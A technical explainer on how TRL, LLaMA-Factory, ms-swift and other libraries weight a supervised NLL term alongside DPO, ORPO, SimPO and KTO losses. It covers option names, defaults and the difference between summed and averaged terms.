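TRL 0.29 removed rpo_alpha, in line with the policy in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* of spreading necessary breaking changes over the 0.x releases. The removal is easier to notice than the change in version 0.10.1 because passing rpo_alpha to DPOConfig, the class that holds the trainer's settings, now raises a Python error.

In current versions, users choose one or more losses through loss_type and weight them through loss_weights. The standard DPO loss is called "sigmoid" and the supervised term "sft". With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the total is

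$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The default loss is "sigmoid" alone, so TRL adds no supervised term unless the user asks for one. If the user lists several losses without weights, TRL gives each a weight of 1.0. Adding "sft" to the list and changing nothing else therefore matches an rpo_alpha of 1.

| Script written for | Old setting | Weight on "sigmoid" now | Weight on "sft" now |
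|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.9.4 | rpo_alpha = $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | 1.0 |
| TRL 0.10.1 up to the removal | rpo_alpha = $\alpha$ | 1.0 | $\alpha$ |

Matching the weights may not reproduce an old run, because other defaults have also changed. The default learning rate was 5e-5 in version 0.9.4 and is now 1e-6. Version 0.9.4 cut each sequence, including the prompt, to 512 tokens unless the user set a maximum length, and the current default is 1,024. Tokens cut from a chosen response are left out of both the DPO loss and the supervised term.

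The list can hold more than two losses. Hugging Face gives the example of Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a method for models that handle images as well as text. It uses a weight of 0.8 on "sigmoid", 0.2 on "bco_pair" and 1.0 on "sft". The "bco_pair" loss trains the model as a classifier that labels chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0. When the Liger kernel, an add-on that speeds up training and saves memory, is switched on, the DPO trainer accepts only a single loss, so the supervised term cannot be added.

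The effect of a given "sft" weight also depends on the preference loss. The option "sigmoid_norm" divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before computing the DPO loss. For a 200-token response, this cuts the preference loss's initial coefficient from 0.05 to 0.00025 if $\beta$ stays at 0.1. The relative weight of an averaged supervised term then starts at 20, compared with 0.1 under "sigmoid". To keep the same balance, anyone who switches between the two losses needs to adjust the supervised weight or $\beta$, which should be higher under "sigmoid_norm".

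With the "hinge" loss, the coefficient of the preference gradient stays at $\beta$ until the reward margin reaches 1, then drops abruptly to zero. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, pairs with a gap of more than 10 nats therefore train the model only through the supervised term.

### Which tokens count, and how TRL averages them

The supervised term should cover the chosen response but not the prompt. In version 0.9.4, the DPO trainer labeled prompt tokens −100 by default so that the loss would skip them. Version 0.10.1 added a fix titled "Add ignore_index in DPOTrainer's nn.CrossEntropyLoss". CrossEntropyLoss is a function in PyTorch, the library TRL is built on, that computes an NLL from a model's predictions. It skips tokens whose label matches ignore_index. PyTorch's default is also −100, so the fix matters mainly to users who had changed TRL's label. Without the fix, changing the label to 0 would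 have trained the model to predict token 0 throughout the prompt.

The name of the function also indicates how TRL averages the NLL. By default, CrossEntropyLoss adds up the losses of all the unmasked tokens it receives and divides by their number. If the trainer passes it all the chosen responses in a batch together and keeps that default, the average runs over the batch's tokens and not over each response separately. For $N$ responses with lengths $|y_i|$ and mean length $\bar{L}$, the two kinds of average are

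$$\text{per response:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{|y_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{over the batch:}\quad \frac{\sum_i -\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i |y_i|} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\bar{L}}$$

The calculations in the previous section assumed per-response averaging, in which each response's log-probability has the coefficient $\alpha/|y_i|$. Batch averaging replaces it with $\alpha/\bar{L}$, which is the same for every response in the batch. Long responses therefore get a larger supervised coefficient than under per-response averaging, and short ones get a smaller coefficient. The following table shows the initial relative weight for batches of two pairs, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

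| Chosen response | Other chosen response in the batch | Averaged per response | Averaged over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 50 tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 tokens | 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With batch averaging, the relative weight on a short response depends on the other responses in its batch. In the second row, one long response reduces it by a factor of about ten. The effect is smaller in larger batches. In a batch of eight, TRL's current default per device, combining one 1,000-token response with seven 50-token responses lowers the relative weight on the short ones from 0.40 to 0.12.

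How a user divides a batch can also change the effect of the supervised term. When memory is short, developers often use gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch in smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* notes that in GRPO, another TRL method, averaging over tokens covers each piece separately and not the accumulated batch. If the DPO trainer works the same way, processing one pair at a time averages the supervised term over each response instead of over the whole batch. Two runs with the same weights and total batch size could then differ in how strongly the supervised term acts on short and long responses. The DPO loss is unaffected because it counts every pair equally however the pairs are grouped.

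Hugging Face defines "sft" in the current documentation as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss but doesn't specify how it is averaged. A user can check by running a small test with a learning rate of zero. The model then stays identical to the reference, so the DPO loss is 0.693 and the rest of the reported loss comes from the supervised term. Suppose a batch contains a 50-token response with an NLL of 2 nats per token and a 1,000-token response with an NLL of 1 nat per token. With both weights at 1, the total loss is 2.19 if the trainer averages per response and 1.74 if it averages over all tokens in the batch. If the trainer sums over tokens and averages over the two pairs, the total is about 551.

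### Four methods called RPO

The RPO in rpo_alpha stands for Reasoning Preference Optimization, from the title of Pang and colleagues' paper. In each round of their method, the current model generates several step-by-step solutions to each problem, the developers pair solutions that reach the correct answer with ones that don't, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO plus the supervised term. TRL provides the loss but doesn't automate the rounds.

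Liu and colleagues (2024) use the same initials for Regularized Preference Optimization, in a paper subtitled *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*. They address overoptimization, in which a model learns to produce responses that score well only because of errors in the learned reward. Their loss also adds a supervised term to DPO, and they prove that it guards against such responses. The documentation for version 0.9.4 confusingly uses "RPO" for two papers in one sentence, which describes the loss of the iterative method as "related to the RPO loss in this paper".

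The two losses have the same form, but the methods differ in their data and purpose. Pang and colleagues generate new pairs in every round and want the model to produce correct reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues use the supervised term to limit the damage from errors in the reward.

NVIDIA's Reward-aware Preference Optimization uses scores from a reward model as well as the preference labels. It trains the reward margin between two responses to match the difference between their scores, so a slightly better response should end up with a smaller margin than a much better one. Its central parameter scales that score difference and is unrelated to the weight on an NLL term.

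The fourth name, Relative Preference Optimization, belongs to a method that also compares responses to different but related prompts. The name appears in the settings of EasyDeL, a training library whose DPO options closely follow TRL's. Zare Chavoshi (2025), in *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer.dpo_config*, describes rpo_alpha as the alpha parameter for Relative Preference Optimization, with a default of None, which switches the option off. This expansion of the initials is probably a mistake, because the option shares its name with TRL's, which Hugging Face linked to an iterative method and an SFT loss on chosen responses.

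### The two TRL recipes

Hugging Face gives a configuration for each of the two papers that combine DPO with a supervised term. Both use the "sigmoid" (DPO) loss with a weight of 1.0 and add the "sft" loss, with a weight of 1.0 for Pang and colleagues and 0.005 for Liu and colleagues. The Pang configuration sets nothing else, so TRL's defaults apply. The Liu configuration also sets $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The last three rows of the table are calculated for a chosen response of 200 tokens.

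| | Pang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weight | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 (TRL default) | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 (TRL default) | 5e-7 |
| Epochs | 3 (TRL default) | 1 |
| Initial relative weight, averaged NLL | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Margin at which the two pulls are equal, averaged NLL | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Initial relative weight, summed NLL | 20 | 1 |

The supervised weights differ by a factor of 200, but their weights relative to DPO differ only by a factor of 20, because the lower $\beta$ in the second recipe also weakens DPO's gradient tenfold. The supervised and DPO gradients on the chosen response become equal in size at a gap of about 29 nats in the first recipe and about 600 nats in the second. Few pairs are likely to reach 600 nats in one epoch at a low learning rate, so DPO would dominate the second recipe throughout training.

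With an averaged NLL, the second recipe's supervised term is also too weak in most cases to keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling. At the start of training, it turns a decrease into an increase only for pairs whose ratio $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle / \|g_w\|^2$ lies between 1 and 1.005. With a summed NLL, the same weight of 0.005 would double DPO's initial push on the chosen response and prevent the decrease for every pair with a ratio below 2.

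Hugging Face takes the value of 0.005 from an appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper, and the configuration doesn't show whether their code summed or averaged the NLL. If it summed, a user who copies the recipe into a trainer that averages gets a supervised term about 200 times weaker than the original for 200-token responses. Restoring the original balance would require a weight of about 1.0, the same as in the first recipe.

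## LLaMA-Factory's mixing coefficient and similar options in other libraries

LLaMA-Factory, an open-source toolkit for training language models, calls its supervised weight `pref_ftx`. Other training libraries have similar options, and most leave them off by default. The same value can have different effects in different libraries because some sum the NLL and others average it, and in some the weight also reduces the preference loss.

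### The pref_ftx option

LLaMA Factory's *Arguments* describes pref_ftx as the coefficient of the SFT loss in DPO training. The default is 0.0, both there and in a copy of the library's argument file, *finetuning args*, so a DPO run that leaves the option out has no supervised term. For example, the sample configuration in KTransformers' *DPO Training with LLaMA-Factory* sets $\beta$ to 0.1 and the loss to "sigmoid", the standard DPO loss, and doesn't mention pref_ftx.

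When the option is above zero, the trainer adds the token-averaged NLL of the chosen response to the loss of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \texttt{pref\_ftx} \cdot \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

This account of the trainer's code is unconfirmed, but it fits the function that computes the log-probabilities, which the blogger spike reproduces in *LLM*. The function returns each response's summed log-probability and number of unmasked tokens, so the trainer can use the sum in the DPO loss and divide it by the token count for the supervised term.

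If the formula is right, LLaMA-Factory averages over each response separately. A pref_ftx of 1 then has an initial relative weight of 0.1 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen response has 200 tokens. This weight would not depend on the other responses in the batch or on how the user splits the batch into equal pieces for gradient accumulation.

The function leaves masked tokens out of both the sum and the count, so the DPO loss and the supervised term cover the same tokens. By default, LLaMA Factory truncates inputs at 2,048 tokens and doesn't train on prompts.

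Older configuration files use the name `dpo_ftx`, although this too is unconfirmed. The current prefix, `pref`, suits the wider range of losses the library now supports. Its changelog lists support for DPO in August 2023, ORPO in March 2024, and KTO and SimPO in May 2024. The help text for `pref_ftx` still mentions only DPO.

Users who turn the option on will want to check whether the chosen log-probability stops falling, but some versions log it under the wrong name. In the code that spike copied in late 2024, the names "logps/chosen" and "logps/rejected" were swapped, so the log-probability of the chosen responses appeared under "logps/rejected". The reward metrics were named correctly.

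The values from spike's run, which trained a vision-language model on 5,733 image-description pairs, fit this swap. The chosen reward fell to about −12 and the rejected reward to about −17, which are drops of about 120 and 170 nats at the default $\beta$ of 0.1. The curve labelled "rejected" covered a range of 130 nats, close to the drop for the chosen responses, and the curve labelled "chosen" covered 180, close to the drop for the rejected responses. On affected versions, the chosen reward is the safer metric to watch.

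### pref_ftx with other preference losses

LLaMA-Factory's `pref_loss` option has six values: "sigmoid", "hinge", "ipo", "kto_pair", "orpo" and "simpo". The argument file rejects label smoothing with any loss except "sigmoid" but has no such check for `pref_ftx`, so the supervised term appears to be available with all six. With "orpo", it would be added to the supervised term ORPO already contains.

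The same pref_ftx has very different effects under different losses. SimPO has no reference model and compares token-averaged log-probabilities. IPO uses a squared error that pulls the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. The table gives the initial relative weight of the supervised term when pref_ftx is 1 and the other settings are at the library's defaults ($\beta = 0.1$ and a SimPO target margin of 0.5). These values assume that LLaMA-Factory averages log-probabilities over tokens for SimPO and IPO but sums them for the other two losses, and that under SimPO the two responses start with equal average log-probabilities.

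| pref_loss | Chosen response of 200 tokens | Chosen response of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| hinge | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| ipo | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| simpo | 16 | 16 |

When the preference loss and the supervised term both average over tokens, their relative weight does not depend on response length. SimPO's gradient is also very weak at a $\beta$ of 0.1, which is far below the usual setting. ms-swift's *RLHF*, the documentation for ModelScope's training library, lists SimPO defaults of 2.0 for $\beta$ and 1.0 for the target margin, which would give a relative weight of 0.68. A LLaMA-Factory user who changes only pref_loss, from "sigmoid" to "simpo", would turn a run dominated by the preference loss into one dominated by the supervised term.

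Label smoothing changes the balance in another way. It allows for mislabelled pairs by treating each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which turns DPO's coefficient on the chosen response into

$$a = \beta\left(\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\right)$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the coefficient starts at 0.04 instead of 0.05 and reaches zero at a margin of 2.2. Beyond that margin, the preference loss pushes the chosen response's probability down and the rejected one's up. In the 200-token example with a pref_ftx of 1, the combined loss still pushes the chosen response's probability up until the margin reaches 2.9.

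The argument file also has `pref_bco_weight`, which adds the classifier loss from TRL's MPO recipe. LLaMA-Factory has no weight for the DPO loss, so a user who copies the recipe has to divide its other two weights, 0.2 and 1.0, by DPO's 0.8. This gives a `pref_bco_weight` of 0.25 and a `pref_ftx` of 1.25, which keeps the recipe's proportions if both libraries compute the three losses the same way.

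### Rescaling in the KTO trainer

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, so a batch can contain any number of desirable ones. The supervised term should apply only to these. If the trainer added the term to their losses and averaged over the whole batch, the term would be weak in batches with few desirable responses.

LLaMA-Factory's KTO trainer compensates by multiplying the term by the batch size $N$ divided by the number of desirable responses $n$. This is also unconfirmed, and the documentation describes pref_ftx only as a DPO option. After averaging over the batch, the supervised part of the loss is

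$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{desirable}} \frac{N}{n}\,\texttt{pref\_ftx}\cdot \text{NLL}_i = \texttt{pref\_ftx} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{desirable}} \text{NLL}_i$$

where $\text{NLL}_i$ is the token-averaged NLL of response $i$. The total supervised weight is therefore the same in every batch with at least one desirable response. In a batch of eight with two desirable responses, each has half of that weight, compared with an eighth without the rescaling.

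The drawback is that a response's weight depends on its batch. The only desirable response in a batch of eight counts eight times as much as each response in a batch where all eight are desirable.

The rescaling also has no effect when the trainer processes one response at a time, because the batch size and the number of desirable responses are then both 1, which makes the factor 1. If gradients are accumulated over eight such steps, each desirable response gets an eighth of the weight, regardless of how many of the eight are desirable.

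KTO has its own weights for unbalanced data, called `kto_chosen_weight` and `kto_rejected_weight` in LLaMA-Factory, both 1.0 by default. ms-swift repeats the KTO paper's recommendation that the weight on desirable responses times their number be between 1 and 4/3 times the same product for undesirable ones. With four undesirable responses for each desirable one and an undesirable weight of 1, this gives a desirable weight between 4 and 5.33.

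In such a dataset, a typical large batch has a rescaling factor of 5. If the user follows the recommendation, the KTO term for desirable responses strengthens about as much as the supervised term, and their ratio stays within 25% of what it would be with neither adjustment. If the user leaves both KTO weights at 1.0, the supervised term becomes five times as strong relative to KTO.

### Additive weights and convex mixes

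The formulas so far are additive: the supervised weight changes and the preference loss stays at full strength. Some code uses a convex mix instead, in which raising one weight lowers the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{convex}} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad 0 \le w < 1$$

Taking $1-w$ out of the formula shows the equivalent additive weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{convex}} = (1-w)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{w}{1-w}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

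A convex weight of 0.2 therefore matches an additive weight of 0.25, and an additive weight of 1 matches a convex weight of 0.5. The relative weights in the next table are for the start of DPO training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an NLL averaged over 200 tokens.

| Convex weight $w$ | Additive weight $\alpha$ | Initial relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.2 |
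| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |

Confusing the two conventions does little harm at small values, where they nearly agree. The error grows at larger values, and a user who copies a convex weight of 0.9 into an additive option gets a supervised term ten times too weak. The convex scale also makes an averaged term look stronger than it is. For the example pair in the section on gradients, the first step raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's only if the relative weight is between 0.2 and 0.875. With an averaged term, this requires a convex weight between 0.67 and 0.90, so an equal mix of the two losses gives the supervised term too little weight.

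The factor $1-w$ shrinks the whole loss. AdamW largely cancels this and other rescalings, but the logged values change. At a convex weight of 0.9, the DPO term starts at 0.069 instead of 0.693, so loss curves from convex and additive runs are not comparable even when the balance between the two terms is the same.

Libraries with a separate weight for each loss can express either form. With weights $w_1$ on the preference loss and $w_2$ on the NLL, the equivalent additive weight is $w_2/w_1$.

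### The options in ms-swift

ms-swift has used more than one definition. An early 2.x release had an option called `sft_beta`, a convex weight with a default of 0.1. That name, formula and default are unconfirmed. Later 2.x releases have `rpo_alpha`, which ms-swift's *Human Preference Alignment Training Documentation* describes as the coefficient of the SFT loss, with a default of 1. Under that default, a user who asks for DPO and sets nothing else gets DPO plus a supervised term.

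The sample scripts in the same documentation train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an rpo_alpha of 0.1, which makes the supervised term a tenth as strong as it would be with the default of 1. The value may be left over from the older option. A convex weight of 0.1 is equivalent to an additive weight of about 0.11, so the change of formula would hardly have affected the scripts.

| ms-swift 2.x setting | Equivalent additive weight | Initial relative weight, NLL averaged over 200 tokens |
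|---|---|---|
| sft_beta = 0.1 (unconfirmed) | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| rpo_alpha = 0.1, sample scripts | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| rpo_alpha = 1, default | 1 | 0.1 |

These figures assume that ms-swift applied rpo_alpha to the supervised term, as its documentation states. In TRL 0.9.4, an option of the same name multiplied the DPO loss instead. If an ms-swift release passed the value unchanged to that version of TRL, the sample scripts would have trained with an additive weight of 10 and a relative weight of 1, a hundred times the intended figure. Anyone reproducing an old ms-swift run therefore needs to know which versions of both libraries it used.

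The documentation for version 4.4 states that `rpo_alpha` mixes a proportion of SFT loss into the DPO loss to make training more stable, and gives no default. The option's history suggests that it is an additive weight, although "proportion" could also be read as a convex mix. As in TRL, users can also list several losses in `loss_type` and weight them with `loss_weights`. If the list already includes an SFT loss, setting `rpo_alpha` might add the supervised term twice.

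Both versions of the documentation recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses before starting DPO. Rafailov and colleagues argued that this initial fine-tuning makes the likelihood of chosen responses tend to fall during DPO, so users who follow the advice have more reason to add a supervised term.

### Together AI, Twinkle and EasyDeL

Together AI, which fine-tunes models as a cloud service, has an `--rpo-alpha` option that adds the NLL of the chosen responses to the loss with the given weight. The default is 0.0. Another option, off by default, divides DPO's log-ratios by response length. As with TRL's "sigmoid_norm", turning it on makes the supervised term on a 200-token response 200 times stronger relative to DPO.

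A third option, `--simpo-gamma`, has the same effect less visibly. Any value above zero turns on length normalization and removes the reference model from the loss, which produces SimPO. A user who adds it to a working DPO configuration therefore needs to choose `--rpo-alpha` again.

Together AI's documentation gives 0.7 as an example of a high $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference. In ordinary DPO with that $\beta$, an --rpo-alpha of 1 has an initial relative weight of only 0.014 if the service averages the NLL over 200 tokens.

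Users of a hosted service may not be able to read the training code, but they can tell from the first logged loss whether the service averages or sums, using the test described for TRL.

In Twinkle, another training toolkit, the option is called `sft_weight` and is described as the weight of an additional SFT loss on chosen responses. The sample code sets it to 0.0. Another option, `reference_free`, allows the loss to run without reference log-probabilities. The preference loss then no longer starts at 0.693 for every pair, because the margin depends on how likely each response already is under the model. If the chosen response starts out 30 nats more likely than the rejected one and $\beta$ is 0.1, the pair begins with a margin of 3, and the supervised term is already about ten times as strong relative to the preference loss as it would be at a margin of zero.

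EasyDeL, whose rpo_alpha is off by default, has a setting that affects the supervised term later in training. According to Zare Chavoshi, this setting periodically updates the reference model by blending it with the model being trained. It is also off by default, and the default interval between updates is 64 steps.

Each update of the reference model brings the margins back towards zero and restores DPO's gradient. The supervised term's relative weight then drops back towards its starting value and may never become large. Because rewards are measured against the reference model, each update also brings the chosen reward back towards zero, even if the chosen response has lost likelihood since the start of training. The log-probabilities are therefore a better check for likelihood displacement than the rewards.

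### OpenRLHF, NeMo RL, PaddleNLP, Axolotl and HALOs

The option names, defaults and formulas for these five libraries are unconfirmed, and users should check them against the code in their installed version.

OpenRLHF, a library built mainly for reinforcement learning, has an additive weight called `nll_loss_coef`, which defaults to 0. OpenRLHF averages the NLL over the tokens of each chosen response, as LLaMA-Factory does, so weight values should carry over between the two libraries.

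NVIDIA's NeMo RL has separate weights for the preference loss (`preference_loss_weight`, normally 1) and the SFT loss (`sft_loss_weight`, normally 0). For each loss, the user can choose to sum or average over tokens, and the default is to sum. With a summed NLL, an `sft_loss_weight` of 0.005 has the same effect on a 200-token response as a `pref_ftx` of 1 in LLaMA-Factory. On a 1,000-token response, the summed term would be five times as strong as the averaged one. These settings are in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*.

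PaddleNLP, the language library for Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework, has a similar pair of weights, `pref_loss_ratio` and `sft_loss_ratio`, with defaults of 1.0 and 0.0. They don't have to sum to 1, so the mix is convex only if the user picks values that do. PaddleNLP's *PaddlePaddle Large Model Suite DPO Documentation* describes how users can switch from DPO to SimPO or ORPO by changing only the loss type. As in LLaMA-Factory, a supervised weight tuned for one loss may be badly wrong for another.

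Axolotl trains with TRL and reads its settings from a configuration file. It passes `rpo_alpha` to TRL's DPO trainer, so the parameter's meaning depends on the installed TRL version.

HALOs, a research library from the developers of KTO, includes a version of SLiC, a hinge loss on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Its `lambda_coef` setting multiplies the summed NLL of the chosen response. Until the difference reaches the target, the hinge loss has a gradient coefficient of 1 on the chosen log-probability, so the relative weight of the NLL term equals `lambda_coef` regardless of response length.

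### Options and defaults

Entries with an asterisk are unconfirmed. "Open" means that the available documentation doesn't settle the point.

| Library and version | Option | Default | Additive or convex | Summed or averaged | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory, DPO | pref_ftx | 0.0 | Additive* | Averaged per response* | Unmasked tokens of the chosen response* |
| LLaMA-Factory, KTO | pref_ftx | 0.0 | Additive, rescaled by batch* | Averaged per response* | Desirable responses* |
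| ms-swift, early 2.x | sft_beta* | 0.1* | Convex* | Open | Open |
| ms-swift, later 2.x | rpo_alpha | 1 | Additive* | Open | Open |
| ms-swift 4.4 | rpo_alpha | Open | Additive* | Open | Open |
| Together AI | --rpo-alpha | 0.0 | Additive | Open | Selected (chosen) samples |
| Twinkle | sft_weight | 0.0 in sample code | Additive | Open | Chosen responses |
| EasyDeL | rpo_alpha | None (off) | Open | Open | Open |
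| OpenRLHF | nll_loss_coef* | 0* | Additive* | Averaged per response* | Chosen responses* |
| NeMo RL | sft_loss_weight* | 0* | Additive, separate preference weight* | User's choice, summed by default* | Chosen responses* |
| PaddleNLP | sft_loss_ratio* | 0.0* | Additive, separate preference weight* | Open | Chosen responses* |
| Axolotl | rpo_alpha* | Off* | Set by TRL version* | Set by TRL version* | Chosen responses* |
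| HALOs, SLiC | lambda_coef* | Open | Additive* | Summed* | Chosen responses* |

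## ORPO, CPO and other losses with the supervised term built in

Some preference-tuning methods include a supervised term in their definition, so it is active even if the user sets no option for it. The main examples are SLiC-HF, ORPO, CPO and Triple Preference Optimization. Raising the coefficient strengthens the supervised term in all of these except ORPO, where the coefficient multiplies the preference loss and raising it weakens the supervised term relative to that loss.

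### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarization models with a ranking loss and a weighted likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)$$

The ranking loss is positive until the log-probability of the chosen summary exceeds that of the rejected one by $\delta$, which is set to 1 nat. The likelihood term keeps the model close to its starting point without the second copy of the weights that a KL penalty requires.

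The supervised target $y_s$ can differ from the chosen summary. Zhao and colleagues tried both the human-written summary and the best of eight summaries from the model as the target. In the second case, they used a ranking model to run a tournament among the eight, which gave seven pairs. The overall winner is the chosen summary in only three pairs. In the other four, the likelihood term raises the probability of a summary that is not in the pair.

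The next table shows how often an 11-billion-parameter ranking model preferred the output of a 770-million-parameter T5 model to the human-written summary.

| Training after SFT | Supervised target | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.96% |
| Likelihood term only | Best of eight | 65.43% |
| Ranking loss and likelihood term | Best of eight | 85.51% |
| Ranking loss and likelihood term | Human-written summary | 86.21% |

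The choice of target made little difference, while the ranking loss added 20 points. The ranking model had also selected the training pairs, which could inflate its scores, but human raters also favored the ranking loss. Asked to pick the best of four summaries for each of 100 posts, they picked the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the one from likelihood-only training 5%. The table has no run with the ranking loss alone, so it does not show how much the likelihood term contributed.

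### ORPO's loss, step by step

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) add a small preference loss to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because SFT also makes rejected responses more likely. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's preference data, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose as well.

ORPO's loss begins with the token-averaged likelihood of a response:

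$$p(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a $p$ of 0.37, whatever its length. The next step converts $p$ into odds:

$$\text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

A $p$ of 0.37 gives odds of 0.59, and a $p$ of 0.9 gives odds of 9. The log odds ratio, $z$, compares the two responses, and the logistic function turns it into a loss as in DPO:

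$$z = \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(z)$$

The total adds the token-averaged NLL of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p(y_w)$$

Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.8 nats per token and the rejected one −1.0. Their odds are 0.82 and 0.58, so $z$ is 0.34 and the odds-ratio loss is 0.54. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the total loss is 0.8 + 0.054, and the preference part makes up 6% of it.

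The $p$ in ORPO's odds is an average over tokens, so odds of $k$ don't mean that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the whole response than not to, which is how Hong and colleagues explain them. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a probability of $e^{-200}$. If ORPO used that probability as $p$, $1 - p$ would be almost exactly 1, and the odds ratio would be almost exactly the ratio of probabilities.

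ORPO uses odds rather than probabilities because the log odds ratio varies more for the same pair of values. For two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the log of the probability ratio. The model can therefore reach a low loss without pushing the rejected response down as far. If the chosen response has a $p$ of 0.5, a log ratio of 2 requires the rejected response's $p$ to fall to 0.07 with probabilities but only to 0.12 with odds. In a test on UltraFeedback, the probability ratio quickly drove the log-probability of rejected responses below −4 nats per token, whereas the odds ratio did so only after the model had started to overfit.

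### Converting lambda to a supervised weight

In ORPO, $\lambda$ multiplies the preference loss, as `rpo_alpha` did in TRL 0.9.4, so raising $\lambda$ makes the supervised term relatively weaker. In later TRL versions, raising `rpo_alpha` makes the supervised term relatively stronger. Dividing ORPO's loss by $\lambda$ moves the weight to the supervised term, where it becomes $1/\lambda$, or 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

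The division also makes the loss and its gradients ten times larger when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, each step would be ten times longer. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It moves the parameter by

$$\Delta \theta = -\eta\, \frac{\overline{g}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both $\overline{g}$ and $\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}$ by 10, so the step stays almost the same. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the rescaling doesn't affect that either. Hong and colleagues trained with AdamW.

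Gradient clipping is an exception because it uses a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, ORPO gradients with norms of 0.8 and 0.2 both pass unchanged. Dividing them by a $\lambda$ of 0.1 raises the norms to 8 and 2, and clipping then cuts both to 1, so the batch with the larger gradient loses its extra influence.

### ORPO's relative weight

The supervised weight of 10 is not yet the relative weight, because the odds-ratio loss has its own gradient coefficient. The log odds equal $\log p - \log(1-p)$, and their derivative with respect to $\log p$ is $1/(1-p)$. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the token-averaged likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the whole loss is then

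$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\left(1 + \frac{\lambda\,\sigma(-z)}{1-p_w}\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_w + \frac{\lambda\,\sigma(-z)}{1-p_l}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_l$$

In the first bracket, the 1 comes from the supervised term and the fraction from the odds-ratio loss. Their ratio is the relative weight:

$$\text{relative weight} = \frac{(1-p_w)(1+e^{z})}{\lambda}$$

When both responses have a $p$ of 0.37, $z$ is zero. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the weight of the supervised term relative to the preference term is $0.63 \times 2 / 0.1$, or 12.6. Response length cancels out because both terms average over the same tokens. For DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an averaged NLL of weight 1, the relative weight starts at 0.1 for a 200-token response, so ORPO's is 126 times as large.

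| $\lambda$ | Equivalent supervised weight | Relative weight at $p = 0.37$ and equal odds | Where Hong and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.6 | Mistral 7B |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.3 | Llama-2 7B |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.0 | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Ablation |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.3 | Ablation, OPT-350M |

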